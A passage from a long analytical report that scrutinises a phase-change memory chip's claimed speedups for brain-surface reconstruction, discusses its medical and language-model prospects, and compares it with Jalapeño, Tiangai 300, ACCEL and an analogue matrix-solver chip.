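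This defence works only if the chip and the GPU ran the same algorithm. The chip searches for its step length with pulses and drift, and the GPU must have searched in some other way. Suppose the search took three-quarters of the A100's time and the program didn't already use Cai and colleagues' digital method, which cuts search time by up to 77%. Adding that method could make the A100 about 2.4 times faster and reduce the range of speedups to roughly 21 to 202 times.

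The comparison is also more useful to engineers than to users. An engineer wants to know whether drift in a memory cell can replace a slow digital search. To test this, the A100 should run the same solver, tuned as well as possible. A hospital choosing equipment should instead compare the chip with the fastest GPU program that produces equally good surfaces from the same scans, and should measure the time from when the scan arrives.

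## Checking accuracy, reliability and use in surgery

Two programs' surfaces are equally good only if they are equally close to the correct ones. Peking University reports that the chip "performed well" on two standard measures of this closeness, the average symmetric surface distance and the Hausdorff distance. Both are calculated from the distance between each point on one surface and the nearest point on the other.

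### Two measures of surface error

Call the reconstructed surface A and the reference surface B, and let d(a, B) be the distance from a point a to the nearest point of B. The average symmetric surface distance is the mean of these distances in both directions:

ASSD = (sum of d(a, B) over all a + sum of d(b, A) over all b) / (number of points in A + number of points in B)

The Hausdorff distance is the largest of them:

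HD = the greatest value of d(a, B) or d(b, A) at any point

Suppose that five reference points lie in a row, 10 millimetres apart, and that each has one reconstructed point directly above it.

| Height of the reconstructed points (mm) | Average symmetric surface distance | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 mm | 0.4 mm |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1.6 | 0.4 mm | 1.6 mm |

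The average is the same in both rows, but a surgeon working near the fifth point would much prefer the first surface. The Hausdorff distance shows the large error there, but one stray vertex can give an otherwise good mesh a bad score, so researchers often report the distance that 90% or 95% of the points stay within.

Measuring in both directions matters when a program misses a fold. If the reference has a groove 1 millimetre wide and 10 millimetres deep, and the reconstruction runs straight across the opening, every reconstructed point there is within half a millimetre of the groove's walls, but the bottom of the groove is 10 millimetres from the reconstruction.

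刁 writes that the chip showed "advantages" on both measures. Neither 刁 nor the university gives a value or a tolerance, or names a rival. Live in the Future calls the results "clinical-grade", also without giving a number or a clinical standard. For scale, the best adult result in Moradkhani and Bouix's tests of GPU programs was an average distance of about 0.25 millimetres, roughly a tenth of the cortex's thickness.

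刁 adds that the chip suppresses self-intersections and non-manifold artefacts, places where the mesh is not a proper surface, such as an edge shared by three triangles, but again gives no counts. Researchers usually take the reference from FreeSurfer or similar software, in which case a small distance means close agreement with that software, including its mistakes.

### Why the solver's tolerance isn't the anatomical error

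The abstract of the *Science* paper gives an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷. This limits the solver's error in each step, not the error in the finished surface.

Suppose a vertex should move 2.6 millimetres, from the white-matter surface to the pial surface, but the network's velocities are 4% too low. Even a perfect solver would leave the vertex about 0.1 millimetres short. On CortexODE's scale, where one unit is about 100 millimetres, a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ allows about 10 nanometres of error per step. A thousand such errors would add up to at most 0.01 millimetres, a tenth of the network's error, so a more precise solver would hardly improve this surface.

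A loose tolerance may or may not do harm, depending on how quickly the velocity changes. Take a vertex 2 millimetres from the boundary it should approach, and let the solver cover the whole run in a single RK4 step of length 1. If the motion follows dx/dt = −cx, the step multiplies the vertex's distance from the boundary by

1 − c + c²/2 − c³/6 + c⁴/24

| | Multiplier | Final distance | Correct distance | Error in the solver's units |
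|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 mm | 0.74 mm | 0.00014 |
| c = 4 | 5 | 10 mm | 0.04 mm | 0.0996 |

At a tolerance of 10⁻¹, a solver that estimates its error correctly accepts both steps, even though the surface is nearly perfect in one case and the vertex is a centimetre out of place in the other.

The 478-fold speedup appears to come from the 3.8-millisecond run at this loose tolerance, so the quality of that mesh matters a great deal. Zheng and Valov write that the chip keeps genus 0 at the tolerances reported in the paper. This is a weak test because the solver moves the vertices without changing which of them share an edge, so the count V − E + F would stay the same even if a vertex were a centimetre out of place.

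No available account gives a surface distance or a share of self-intersecting triangles for the fastest run, at a tolerance of 10⁻¹, so that run could have produced a good mesh or a useless one. To settle this, the team would need to report the time, both distances and the number of self-intersections for each tolerance, using the same mesh resolution throughout.

### Open questions about the hardware

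Zheng and Valov end their commentary by asking whether each cell can reliably hold more levels, whether the controlled drift stays stable over a wider range of temperatures, and how much accumulated drift error the numerical method can tolerate in long operation. They also point out that identical cells can respond differently to the same pulse, and that a single cell's response changes after many pulses.

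According to a news aggregator, the team reports stable operation from 0 to 70 °C, an endurance of 10¹⁰ write cycles, and a scheme that spreads wear across the rows of the array. Neither the university's account nor the commentary includes these claims, so they need a better source. The temperature range is a common specification for commercial chips, so it is plausible but could also be a design target rather than a test result.

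More levels would give the network more precise weights. The chip's eight weight levels range from 10 to 45 microsiemens, so they are about 5 microsiemens apart if the spacing is even. Over the same range, 16 levels would be 2.3 microsiemens apart and 32 would be 1.1 apart. Maier gives the spread of the written values only as less than 1 microsiemens, so it's unclear how many levels would fit without overlapping. *12-state multi-level cell storage implemented in a 128 Mb phase change memory* (2021) described 12 states per cell in a much larger memory, so the 16 levels in the new chip are a modest advance. Designers can also divide one weight among several cells, though this requires a larger array.

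Temperature affects the two arrays differently. The glassy material conducts better when warm, so heating the drift array lengthens the solver's steps. If a step becomes 20% longer, RK4's error grows by a factor of about 2.5 (1.2⁵). The error check should reject any step that is now too long.

However, the check can't correct timing errors in the solver. If a cell's conductance is 5% higher than its recorded value and the cell itself multiplies the velocity, the surface moves as if 5% more time had passed. Each step may still be accurate for its actual length, but the surface can overshoot the place where it should stop. Heating the weight array changes the velocities themselves, and a more careful solver can't correct them.

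Drift in the weights causes the same kind of undetected error, but a hospital could reduce it by writing the weights well before an operation. With a drift exponent of 0.05, weights written one hour before a four-hour operation would lose another 7.7% of their conductance during it, compared with 0.8% if they were written a day before. The machine would still need to rescale its outputs before the operation to correct for the average loss.

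### How long the drift array might last

Writing wears out phase-change cells. The weight array needs few writes because its values stay fixed during a run, but the drift array changes constantly. If it writes to one cell once per 2.12-millisecond iteration, an endurance of 10¹⁰ writes lasts

10¹⁰ × 0.00212 seconds = 21.2 million seconds ≈ 245 days

of continuous use. Spreading the writes evenly over N rows multiplies this by N. The published accounts don't give the number of rows in the drift array, but 128 would match the largest weight matrix.

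Earlier work by Song Zhitang's group helps show whether 10¹⁰ cycles is realistic. *Atomic-Scale Observation of Carbon Distribution in High-Performance Carbon-Doped Ge₂Sb₂Te₅* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 10⁸ cycles for 128-megabit memory chips. The researchers had added carbon to GST, the usual material, because GST wears out early without it. *Extended switching endurance of phase change memory through nano-confined cell structure* (2025) reports more than 1.1 × 10¹¹ cycles for a device that combines carbon-doped material with a more confined cell.

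| Endurance | One cell, one write per iteration | Writes spread over 128 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ cycles (memory chips, 2019) | 2.5 days | 314 days |
| 10¹⁰ cycles (the aggregator's figure) | 245 days | 86 years |
| 1.1 × 10¹¹ cycles (improved device, 2025) | 7.4 years | About 950 years |

The claimed endurance is believable because it falls between the two earlier results. It is less certain that the figure applies to the new chip, since Maier identifies the chip's material only as GST and doesn't mention carbon.

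One write per iteration is probably too low an estimate. In Maier's description, a failed error check triggers another cycle of SET, RESET and drift, and each cycle contains at least two pulses. Ten writes per iteration would reduce the 245 days to 25, or the 86 years to 8.6. The writes also have to be spread evenly, which requires calibrating the drift of each row. A cell's drift can change enough to make its calibration wrong long before the cell stops switching, so the useful life of the drift array may be shorter than its endurance suggests.

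Wear is unlikely to matter for occasional use. At one write per iteration, a single cell would reach 10¹⁰ writes after about 1,470 four-hour operations. A device that runs continuously would need cells that withstand more writes.

### Surgical navigation

Yang told Guangming Daily that the chip could in future provide real-time hardware for navigation during brain surgery. A navigation system lines up the patient's head with a scan taken before the operation and shows the surgeon where an instrument is on that scan. The alignment becomes less accurate after the surgeon opens the skull and the dura, the tough membrane under it. Fluid drains out, and the brain, which had been floating in it, sinks under its own weight. Swelling and removing tissue can move it further.

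Live in the Future puts the usual shift at 4 to 6 millimetres, which is more than the thickness of the cortex. Its unsigned article gives no source for this figure, and the shift varies with the patient and the operation. Some hospitals correct for it by scanning the patient again in the operating theatre.

The two surface-building times below come from Maier, and the preparation time comes from Moradkhani and Bouix's test of CortexODE. The other times are rough assumptions.

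| Stage | With the A100 | With the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing surgery and getting the patient into the scanner | 15 min | 15 min |
| MRI scan | 5 min | 5 min |
| Producing and sending the images | 20 s | 20 s |
| Preparing the starting meshes | 23 s | 23 s |
| Building the surfaces at a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ | 21 s | 0.4 s |
| Aligning the result and displaying it | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | 21 min 24 s | 21 min 3 s |

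The surgeon waits 1.6% less. At the loose tolerance, the saving is 1.8 seconds, or about 0.1%. These percentages would change at a hospital with a faster scanner or slower staff, but the scan and the preparation would still take most of the time.

The chip looks more useful with ultrasound, which Live in the Future proposes as an alternative. If a sweep of the probe takes 15 seconds, image processing 5 seconds and display another 5, the chip cuts the total by 30%, from about 69 seconds to 48. A GPU program that builds surfaces in 0.6 seconds would reduce it by almost as much. Either approach would first require training the network on ultrasound, where the boundary between grey and white matter is much harder to see than on MRI. Even on MRI, the open skull and missing tissue could confuse software trained on intact heads.

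Zheng and Valov hope to track the surface continuously during surgery. A tracker could start from the previous mesh and skip most of the preparation. The chip's precise run takes 426 milliseconds, which allows about two updates a second, while the 3.8-millisecond run would allow more than 200.

Brain shift may be too slow to require either rate. If the brain sinks 5 millimetres in ten minutes, it moves about 0.18 millimetres during the A100's 21-second run and 0.004 millimetres during the chip's. Both distances are much less than the width of a voxel. Following the brain's movement with each heartbeat would require more speed and a camera or other sensor fast enough to record it.

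A surgeon removing a deep tumour also needs to know how the tissue below the surface has moved. The cortical mesh doesn't show this directly, so the system would need another model to estimate it.

### Alzheimer's screening

Speed matters less for screening than for surgery. A patient who has spent several minutes in a scanner and will wait days for an appointment wouldn't notice a saving of 21 seconds. The saving matters more to a researcher with an archive of 10,000 scans. At the times in the table, preparation and surface building would take about 122 hours on one A100 and about 65 hours with the chip. Most of the remaining time would be preparation, which the researcher could also speed up by using several machines.

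Small errors are a bigger obstacle to detecting early disease than waiting time. A disease that thinned a 2.6-millimetre cortex by 2% a year would remove about 0.05 millimetres annually. When Ma and colleagues ran one of their networks with longer solver steps, the cortex measured 0.03 millimetres thicker. Changing the solver settings between two visits could therefore hide more than half of a year's thinning. Anyone using the chip for screening should choose a tolerance by scanning the same people twice and checking that their measurements agree.

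Diao also mentions Parkinson's disease and suggests that the chip could help with early screening and monitoring of an illness. A screening test would need evidence from patients that its measurements improve diagnosis, which a benchmark of running times can't provide.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface turns brain signals into commands, such as moving a cursor. It has a much tighter time limit than a scan, but it doesn't need a new model of the cortex for each signal, because the folds barely change from day to day. A surgeon might use such a model once, to decide where to put the electrodes.

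In 刁's article, Yang proposes modelling the brain's changing state, predicting what it will do next and adjusting the device in response. This would use the same kind of mathematics as the surface task, but with a network trained on neural signals instead of scans. Suppose the interface collects signals for 50 milliseconds, takes 5 to filter them and waits up to 17 for the screen to refresh. Replacing a 20-millisecond model with one that takes 2.12 milliseconds on the chip would cut the maximum delay from 92 milliseconds to 74, or by about 19%.

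Of the proposed medical uses, a neural implant suits the hardware best. The model could be much smaller than a brain mesh, low latency is valuable, and an implant can't draw nearly as much power as a data-centre GPU. Body temperature is also fairly constant. But an implant would run day and night, so the 245-day wear estimate would become a practical limit unless the chip spread its writes well. None of the accounts describes a test on neural signals, and the speedup on brain surfaces is weak evidence of how such a test would turn out.

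### Replication, products and trials

As of early December 2026, there is no public report that another group has replicated the result, that a product uses the chip, or that a clinical trial has taken place. Live in the Future also found no announcement of a trial, product or regulatory approval, and estimates that US clearance for a new surgical device of this kind takes three to seven years. It estimates that each chip would cost seven cents to manufacture, but counts only the area of the arrays, which the university gives as 0.28 square millimetres. Under the website's other assumptions, even a 10-square-millimetre chip would cost less than a dollar to make. Developing the software and proving that the device is safe would be the expensive part.

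The Beijing University of Chemical Technology, the first author's new employer, emphasised industry more in its announcement of 24 July. The announcement lists modelling chemical processes, predictive control and monitoring the condition of complex equipment as possible uses. A factory could try these without a medical trial, but the announcement doesn't mention a pilot project either.

Repeating the whole experiment would require access to the chip or to a factory that can make phase-change cells. Checking the GPU results would be much easier. If the team released its A100 program, trained network and scans, anyone with access to an A100 could time the baseline, try to speed it up and measure the surfaces at both tolerances.

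## Checking whether the speedup carries over to language models

Companies buy most AI GPUs to train and run large language models. A language model first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called prefill, and then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, called decode. Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that each new token in decode requires a pass over all the model's weights, and that the model can't start the next token until it has produced the current one.

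Reading a model's weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 7 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. An A100 that reads 2 terabytes a second needs 3.5 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, so one user can get at most about 290 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Operators reduce the effect of this limit by batching many users together, so that one read of the weights serves all of them.

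An in-memory array doesn't have to read its weights out, so its advantage over a GPU is greatest when few users share each of the GPU's weight reads. The new chip's weight array multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix, and most of a language model's computation is the same operation, so this half of the design could in principle carry over.

The drift-based search for a step length could not carry over to ordinary text generation, which has no step length to search for. A layer that adds a correction to its input resembles one Euler step, but every token passes through the same number of layers, and the program has no error tolerance that could make it reject a layer and try a shorter one. Whatever the search contributes to the 50-fold and 478-fold speedups would be lost.

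### Storing the weights

At 16,384 weights for each 128 × 128 array, a model with a trillion parameters would need

1,000,000,000,000 / 16,384 ≈ 61 million

such arrays, with two trillion memory cells between them. If the chip's 0.28 square millimetres of arrays include just one of this size, 61 million copies would cover 17 square metres, or about 240 of the 300-millimetre wafers on which factories make chips, before adding any converters. Peake lists 288 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's GB300, so two of those GPUs could just hold the same trillion weights in a four-bit format.

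Phase-change cells can be much denser than this. A 128-megabit memory chip of the kind Song's group has worked on has about 134 million cells, enough for 67 million weights. A trillion weights would fill about 15,000 of these chips. But those chips only store data, and circuits for computing with the cells would take up more space.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. This saves a GPU a lot of work, but an in-memory machine would still need a cell pair for every weight, and most of its arrays would sit idle at any moment.

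If a factory could supply all the arrays, a single user might get very fast answers. Suppose the model has 60 layers, each with four multiplications that must run in sequence, and each multiplication takes 180 nanoseconds to pass through the chip's nine pipeline stages. The multiplications for one token would then take 43 microseconds, allowing about 23,000 tokens a second. This estimate leaves out attention, discussed below, and the time to pass results between millions of arrays, which could easily take longer than the multiplications.

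Using fewer arrays and reloading them doesn't work well, because phase-change cells are slow to write. Suppose the chip takes 10 microseconds to write and check one row of weights. Filling 128 rows takes 1.28 milliseconds, 64,000 times as long as the 20-nanosecond clock cycle in which the array multiplies. A single array that loaded the whole trillion-parameter model piece by piece would need nearly 22 hours per token, and its cells would reach 10¹⁰ writes after about 160 tokens. Designers who want to reload weights generally use SRAM, a faster but bulkier memory, as Karfakis and Gupta (2026) note in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*.

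### Precision and the cost of conversion

Many language models already run in four-bit formats on GPUs, so four-bit weights wouldn't rule the chip out. But analogue weights vary from cell to cell and drift, while digital ones stay exactly as written. A whole analogue array also often has to share one scale, which in digital formats is usually shared by only a small group of weights.

Karfakis and Gupta simulated what this does to ordinary language models. Their arrays had 512 rows and 512 columns. One day after writing, the weights had an effective precision of about four bits, similar to the new chip's. They tested phase-change memory and ReRAM, another type of memristor. With ReRAM and six-bit converters, the average score of the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 on four multiple-choice tests fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

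They recovered most of the loss without retraining the model. One correction subtracts the average input before the analogue multiplication and adds its known effect back digitally. Another mixes the outputs so that none is much larger than the rest. For example, if four columns would produce 8, 0, 0 and 0, the mixing can turn them into 4, 4, 4 and −4. The converter then has to cover only −4 to 4 instead of −8 to 8, so its levels can be twice as fine. Digital circuits then undo the mixing. Phi-4 scored 72.2% with these corrections, which add less than 1% to the number of operations.

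The usual alternative is to retrain the model to tolerate the errors. *Analog Foundation Models*, a 2025 study, did this using billions of tokens, and the table includes its results as Karfakis and Gupta report them. All the results are simulated, and the Phi-4 row uses different hardware settings from the other two.

| Model | Parameters | Score with no correction | Corrected without retraining | Retrained |
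|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 27.0% | 72.2% | Not reported |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 72.9% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 36.4% | 42.8% | 45.5% |

Larger models recovered better. With six- and eight-bit converters, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models came within 4 percentage points of their normal scores, while the smallest models fell further short. This is encouraging for bigger models, but a trillion-parameter model would be about 70 times the size of the largest one tested.

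Converters account for a large part of the chip's area and energy use. Each 128 × 128 array produces 128 outputs to convert, so a trillion-parameter model that used all its weights would need 7.8 billion conversions per token. Arrays with 512 rows would cut that to about 2 billion, but each column would then add up more currents and the converter would have to cover a wider range. To save area and energy, designers tend to use coarse converters and accept the errors. Small arrays also cause rounding errors, because a layer with 4,096 inputs has to be split across 32 arrays of 128 rows, and the machine rounds each partial answer before adding it to the others.

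The possible energy saving is still large. For models that fit on the hardware, Karfakis and Gupta cite design studies that project 40 to 140 times the A100's energy efficiency. These projections aren't measurements, and they concern energy, so they don't support a claim about speed.

Physical demonstrations have used much smaller models. In 2025 IBM researchers ran ALBERT, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it, on a 14-nanometre analogue chip. ALBERT's base version has about 12 million parameters. Peake's list of architectures that have "won real deployment" includes GPUs and chips from Google, Amazon, Cerebras and Groq, but no analogue design.

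### Attention and training

A language model also does multiplications in which both sets of numbers change as it runs. In attention, it compares the current token with earlier ones, using numbers it calculated when it processed them. These numbers are stored in the KV cache, which is different for every user and grows with every token. Writing them into phase-change cells would be slow and imprecise, so Karfakis and Gupta use digital circuits for attention, as they do for the model's first and last layers.

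This limits the gain, as Amdahl's law describes. If the digital part took 20% of the original time, making all the other multiplications instantaneous would speed up the model only fivefold. The digital share also grows in long conversations. According to Peake, when many users share a GPU and their conversations are long, the bottleneck becomes reading the KV caches rather than the weights, and in-memory weights can't remove it.

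A machine could combine an analogue chip with a GPU. The Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX has demonstrated a similar combination, pairing its GPU with another supplier's digital chip. According to 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*, the GPU handles prefill and attention, the other chip handles the expert networks, and the company reports a 60% reduction in decode delay. The expert networks would also be the natural part to run on an analogue array, because their weights are fixed.

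Training is harder because it changes the weights by tiny amounts. If the new chip rounded each weight to the nearest level after every update, an update worth 1% of the gap between two levels would disappear, and so would the next hundred. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) saves up small updates until they are large enough to write, and trains only a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. This method improved the fine-tuning of Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters when the arithmetic was noisy.

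That is useful for adapting a finished model, but falls far short of training one from scratch, which takes about 10²⁵ multiplications for a leading model by Peake's estimate. Wear would be a smaller problem, because even a million updates, each writing to every cell once, would use only 1% of a 10⁸-cycle endurance.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño against Nvidia's GB300

Other chip claims from 2026 do concern language models. OpenAI designed Jalapeño with the chipmaker Broadcom to run models, and published its results in August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) says that OpenAI also invited SemiAnalysis to its labs to benchmark the chip.

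| Model | Nvidia system | Peak throughput per kilowatt | End-to-end latency | Throughput per kilowatt at Nvidia's fastest response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times higher | 1.7 times lower | 53.7 times higher |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times higher | 3.6 times lower | 104.3 times higher |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times higher | 3.4 times lower | 56.1 times higher |

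The last column shows how easily a careful test can produce a huge ratio. To reach its maximum of 169 tokens a second for each DeepSeek user, the GB300 has to serve very few users at once, which cuts its throughput to 118 tokens a second per kilowatt. Jalapeño can match that response rate while serving many more users, at 12,258 tokens a second per kilowatt. That is 104 times the GB300's throughput, in the same test that gives a peak advantage of 1.7 times. Like the 478, the 104 is correct for one operating point but misleading as a general description.

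OpenAI divided throughput by each chip's rated power, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by rated power shows that the GB300 has higher throughput per chip, by about 20% on DeepSeek and 30% on Kimi. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* gives a similar lead of 20 to 25%. It adds that OpenAI turned off multi-token prediction, a common way to speed up decode, and that Jalapeño's peak efficiency lead falls to about 1.5 times when the GB300 uses it. OpenAI published no comparison with Rubin, Nvidia's newer GPU. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* says Jalapeño cannot train models.

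### Iluvatar's Tiangai 300 against the H200

Iluvatar's Tiangai 300 is a general-purpose GPU that the company compares with Nvidia's H200. 凤凰网's *国产GPU迈出一大步！天数智芯天垓300实测反超NVIDIA H200* (2026) names Shanghai Yidian as the outside tester. Iluvatar ran the other tests itself.

| Workload | Metric | Tiangai 300 against H200 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models in three kinds of use | Throughput per card | 1.05 times higher | Shanghai Yidian |
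| GLM-5.3 with a 64K-token context | Throughput of the expert networks | 1.15 times higher | Iluvatar |
| Agents with contexts of 8K to 128K tokens | Delay before the first token | 10 to 30% lower | Iluvatar |
| Image generation at a press event | Images per second | 0.101 against 0.086 | Iluvatar |

The Tiangai 300's 17% lead over the H200 in generating images may come mostly from tasks the H200 didn't complete. ServerNews' *Iluvatar CoreX заявила, что ИИ-ускоритель Tiangai 300 обошёл NVIDIA H200* (2026) reports that the H200 completed only 87.5% of the tasks and that the Tiangai 300 took 0.64 seconds longer. If the rates count only finished images, the H200 attempted about 0.098 images a second, and the Tiangai 300's lead in raw speed is about 3%. This agrees with the 2 to 5% that Iluvatar's own laboratory found for generating images and video.

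Unlike Jalapeño, the Tiangai 300 can also train models. In a demonstration with eight cards and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each card achieved 1.33 times the throughput of Nvidia's H100, which is from the same generation as the H200.

### What follows for Nvidia and for China's computing supply

For a company buying computing power for language models, a 5% lead over the H200 on that work matters more than a 478-fold lead on brain surfaces. Peking University doesn't list language models among the new chip's possible uses, and none of the accounts of the chip offers evidence that it will reduce demand for Nvidia's GPUs.

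Jalapeño is a more direct threat to Nvidia. Alexander Harrowell of the research firm Omdia, quoted by TechRadar, called it the biggest competitive threat to Nvidia, because about half of AI infrastructure spending comes from firms that have their own chip programmes or could start one. But OpenAI plans to keep deploying Nvidia chips widely, and Jalapeño's production won't ramp up until 2027.

Specialised chips also risk becoming outdated as models change, a problem GPUs mostly avoid. Zou Xuan, a vice-president of Iluvatar, told 雷峰网 that dedicated hardware can be much faster on a fixed workload, but that models and algorithms still change quickly. Iluvatar sells GPUs and so benefits from this argument, but OpenAI's experience partly supports it. Each new family of models needs new low-level code on Jalapeño, and OpenAI's engineers, with the help of AI, took up to two months to get three unplanned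 models running well. A chip built around a differential-equation solver would need changes to its circuits as well as its code.

The new chip's 40-nanometre process is its most promising feature for China, because American export controls make the most advanced chipmaking equipment hard to get. If analogue arrays made on old processes could run large language models efficiently, China could add computing power without that equipment. The *Science* result doesn't show that they can, and the trillion-parameter calculation suggests they would need a lot of silicon.

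The Tiangai 300 is better evidence of what China can build for this market, although it matches an Nvidia chip two generations older than Rubin. Alibaba calls its Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, but *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (Downing, 2026) notes that the company hasn't given even a theoretical figure for the chip's arithmetic speed. *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (DIGITIMES, 2026) argues that Chinese chipmakers are also competing on software and on how well they combine chips into large systems. China's supply also depends on how many working systems its companies can deliver, which a benchmark of a single chip can't measure.

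## Comparing the claim with earlier laboratory chips said to beat Nvidia

Chinese universities had announced chips with equally striking ratios before July 2026. Headlines put Tsinghua University's ACCEL at 3,000 times the speed of an Nvidia A100 in 2023, and a Peking University chip at 1,000 times the speed of the A100's successor, the H100, in October 2025. Two months later, Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced that its LightGen chip was more than 100 times faster than leading digital chips. All three teams built working hardware and published in respected journals, but the ratios measure different things.

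### ACCEL and the 3,000-fold speedup

ACCEL does most of its computing with light. Etched glass plates bend the light from a picture so that its waves reinforce or cancel each other, which has the same effect as multiplying the picture by a fixed matrix. A 32 × 32 grid of light sensors turns the result into currents, and stored bits connect each sensor to either a positive or a negative wire. The voltage difference between the two wires is the score for one category. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) describes the electronic part as a bridge between optical computing and ordinary digital systems.

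Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues (2023), in *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks*, had their chip, ACCEL, sort photographs into horses, ambulances and wardrobes. It got 82.0% right, compared with 33% for guessing and 85.3% for LeNet-5, a small neural network from the 1990s. They also timed an Nvidia A100 processing one picture at a time with the same accuracy. The A100 took 0.26 milliseconds per picture and ACCEL took 72 nanoseconds, making ACCEL about 3,600 times faster.

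Chen and colleagues defend testing one picture at a time by pointing out that a self-driving car can't wait to collect a batch of pictures before it reacts. That is a good reason to measure latency, but a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour moves only 8 millimetres in 0.26 milliseconds. The energy saving would matter more in a small camera or a wearable device. ACCEL used 4.38 nanojoules per picture, while the A100 used 18.5 millijoules, about 4.2 million times as much.

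The A100 was also nearly idle during this test. Chen and colleagues estimate that a LeNet network needs 21.7 million operations to match ACCEL's accuracy. An A100 running at its TF32 peak could do that many in about 140 nanoseconds, only twice ACCEL's time. If the A100 ran a network of roughly that size in the test, almost all of the 0.26 milliseconds went to something else, such as launching kernels.

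The advantage is smaller when measured in operations per second. The table lists the A100's highest advertised rate for eight-bit arithmetic, which the GPU wouldn't reach on this task.

| Quantity | ACCEL | A100 | ACCEL's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency per picture | 72 ns | 0.26 ms | 3,600 |
| Energy per picture | 4.38 nJ | 18.5 mJ | 4.2 million |
| Operations a second, counting everything the light does | 4,600 trillion | 1,248 trillion | 3.7 |
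| Operations a second, counting what LeNet would need | 301 trillion | 1,248 trillion | 0.24 |

The two operation counts differ by a factor of 15 because the glass plates do a huge matrix multiplication, much of which a digital network wouldn't need for the same accuracy. To their credit, Chen and colleagues published both counts.

Tsinghua University's *Chinese scientists create chip that can perform AI task 3,000 times faster*, a press report on the university's site, links the 3,000 to the chip's rate of 4,600 trillion operations a second. That would mean Nvidia's A100 performs only about 1.5 trillion, less than a tenth of its ordinary 32-bit peak. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3.7X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* (2023) divides the chip's operation rate by the A100's and gets 3.7. However, it wrongly calls the chip simulated and converts 72 nanoseconds per picture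 into 13,000 pictures a second, when the correct figure is nearly 14 million.

The team measured the chip's accuracy and energy use, and derived the 72-nanosecond time from separate measurements of its stages. Each category needs one 24-nanosecond pulse, so three categories take 72 nanoseconds and ten take 240. The fabricated chip can handle at most 16 categories. The time excludes displaying each test picture, which is reasonable because a camera would receive light directly from the scene. The light travelled 28.5 centimetres from the first glass plate to the sensors, so the complete apparatus was much larger than a chip.

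The simulation predicted 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, but the analogue hardware achieved 90.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to coarser optical pixels in the experiment. Adding a small digital network after the chip raised accuracy to 97.1%.

Dai Qionghai, one of the team's leaders, said after publication that the team had only prototype samples for specific functions, according to another report on Tsinghua University's site. MakeSens, a Beijing company that one of the researchers co-founded, helped develop ACCEL and had launched a different low-power analogue chip a few months before the paper. The clearest successor to ACCEL is LightGen, whose paper has the same first author, Yitong Chen.

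### The matrix solver and a single GPU core

Sun Zhong's group at Peking University built a chip that solves the equation Ax = b for x, where A is a matrix and b is a list of numbers. The chip stores A as conductances in an array of resistive memory (ReRAM). Amplifiers feed the array's output back into it until the currents balance, and the resulting voltages give x.

This answer is rough, so the machine improves it in cycles. Other memory arrays calculate the remaining error, r = b − Ax, with high precision. The rough circuit then solves for a correction, and the machine adds it to x. An example with single numbers shows why this works. Suppose the equation is 3.2x = 8, but the rough circuit can store only 3 instead of 3.2:

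| Cycle | Current x | Remaining error, 8 − 3.2x | Correction, error ÷ 3 | New x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 2.6667 | 2.6667 |
| 2 | 2.6667 | −0.5333 | −0.1778 | 2.4889 |
| 3 | 2.4889 | 0.0356 | 0.0119 | 2.5007 |

The exact answer is 2.5. The rough circuit never becomes more accurate, but each cycle leaves it a smaller error to correct.

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, report that each cycle added about three bits of precision. Their solver reached 24 bits on a 4 × 4 problem after nine cycles, although its memory cells store only three bits each. They also inverted a 16 × 16 matrix by splitting it into blocks, with relative errors of about one in ten million. In a test based on a mobile-phone base station with 128 antennas and eight users, the solver matched the error rate of a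 32-bit digital processor after three cycles.

The speed claim has much weaker support. The team measured about 120 nanoseconds for the rough circuit to solve a 4 × 4 problem and 60 nanoseconds for a multiplication, then used a model to project the speed of larger machines. For 128 × 128 matrices, the projected throughput is about 10 times the digital baseline. That projection assumes a 32 × 32 array for the rough circuit, but the largest the team had built was 8 × 8.

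Two further assumptions raise the ratio. If one array could hold the whole 128 × 128 matrix, throughput would improve by roughly another factor of 10. Faster amplifiers might add a factor of 4. Together these give

10 × 10 × 4 = 400

which Zuo and colleagues describe as "up to three orders of magnitude" in the best case. The three factors are rounded, so the unrounded result may be closer to 1,000, but no existing chip runs at that speed.

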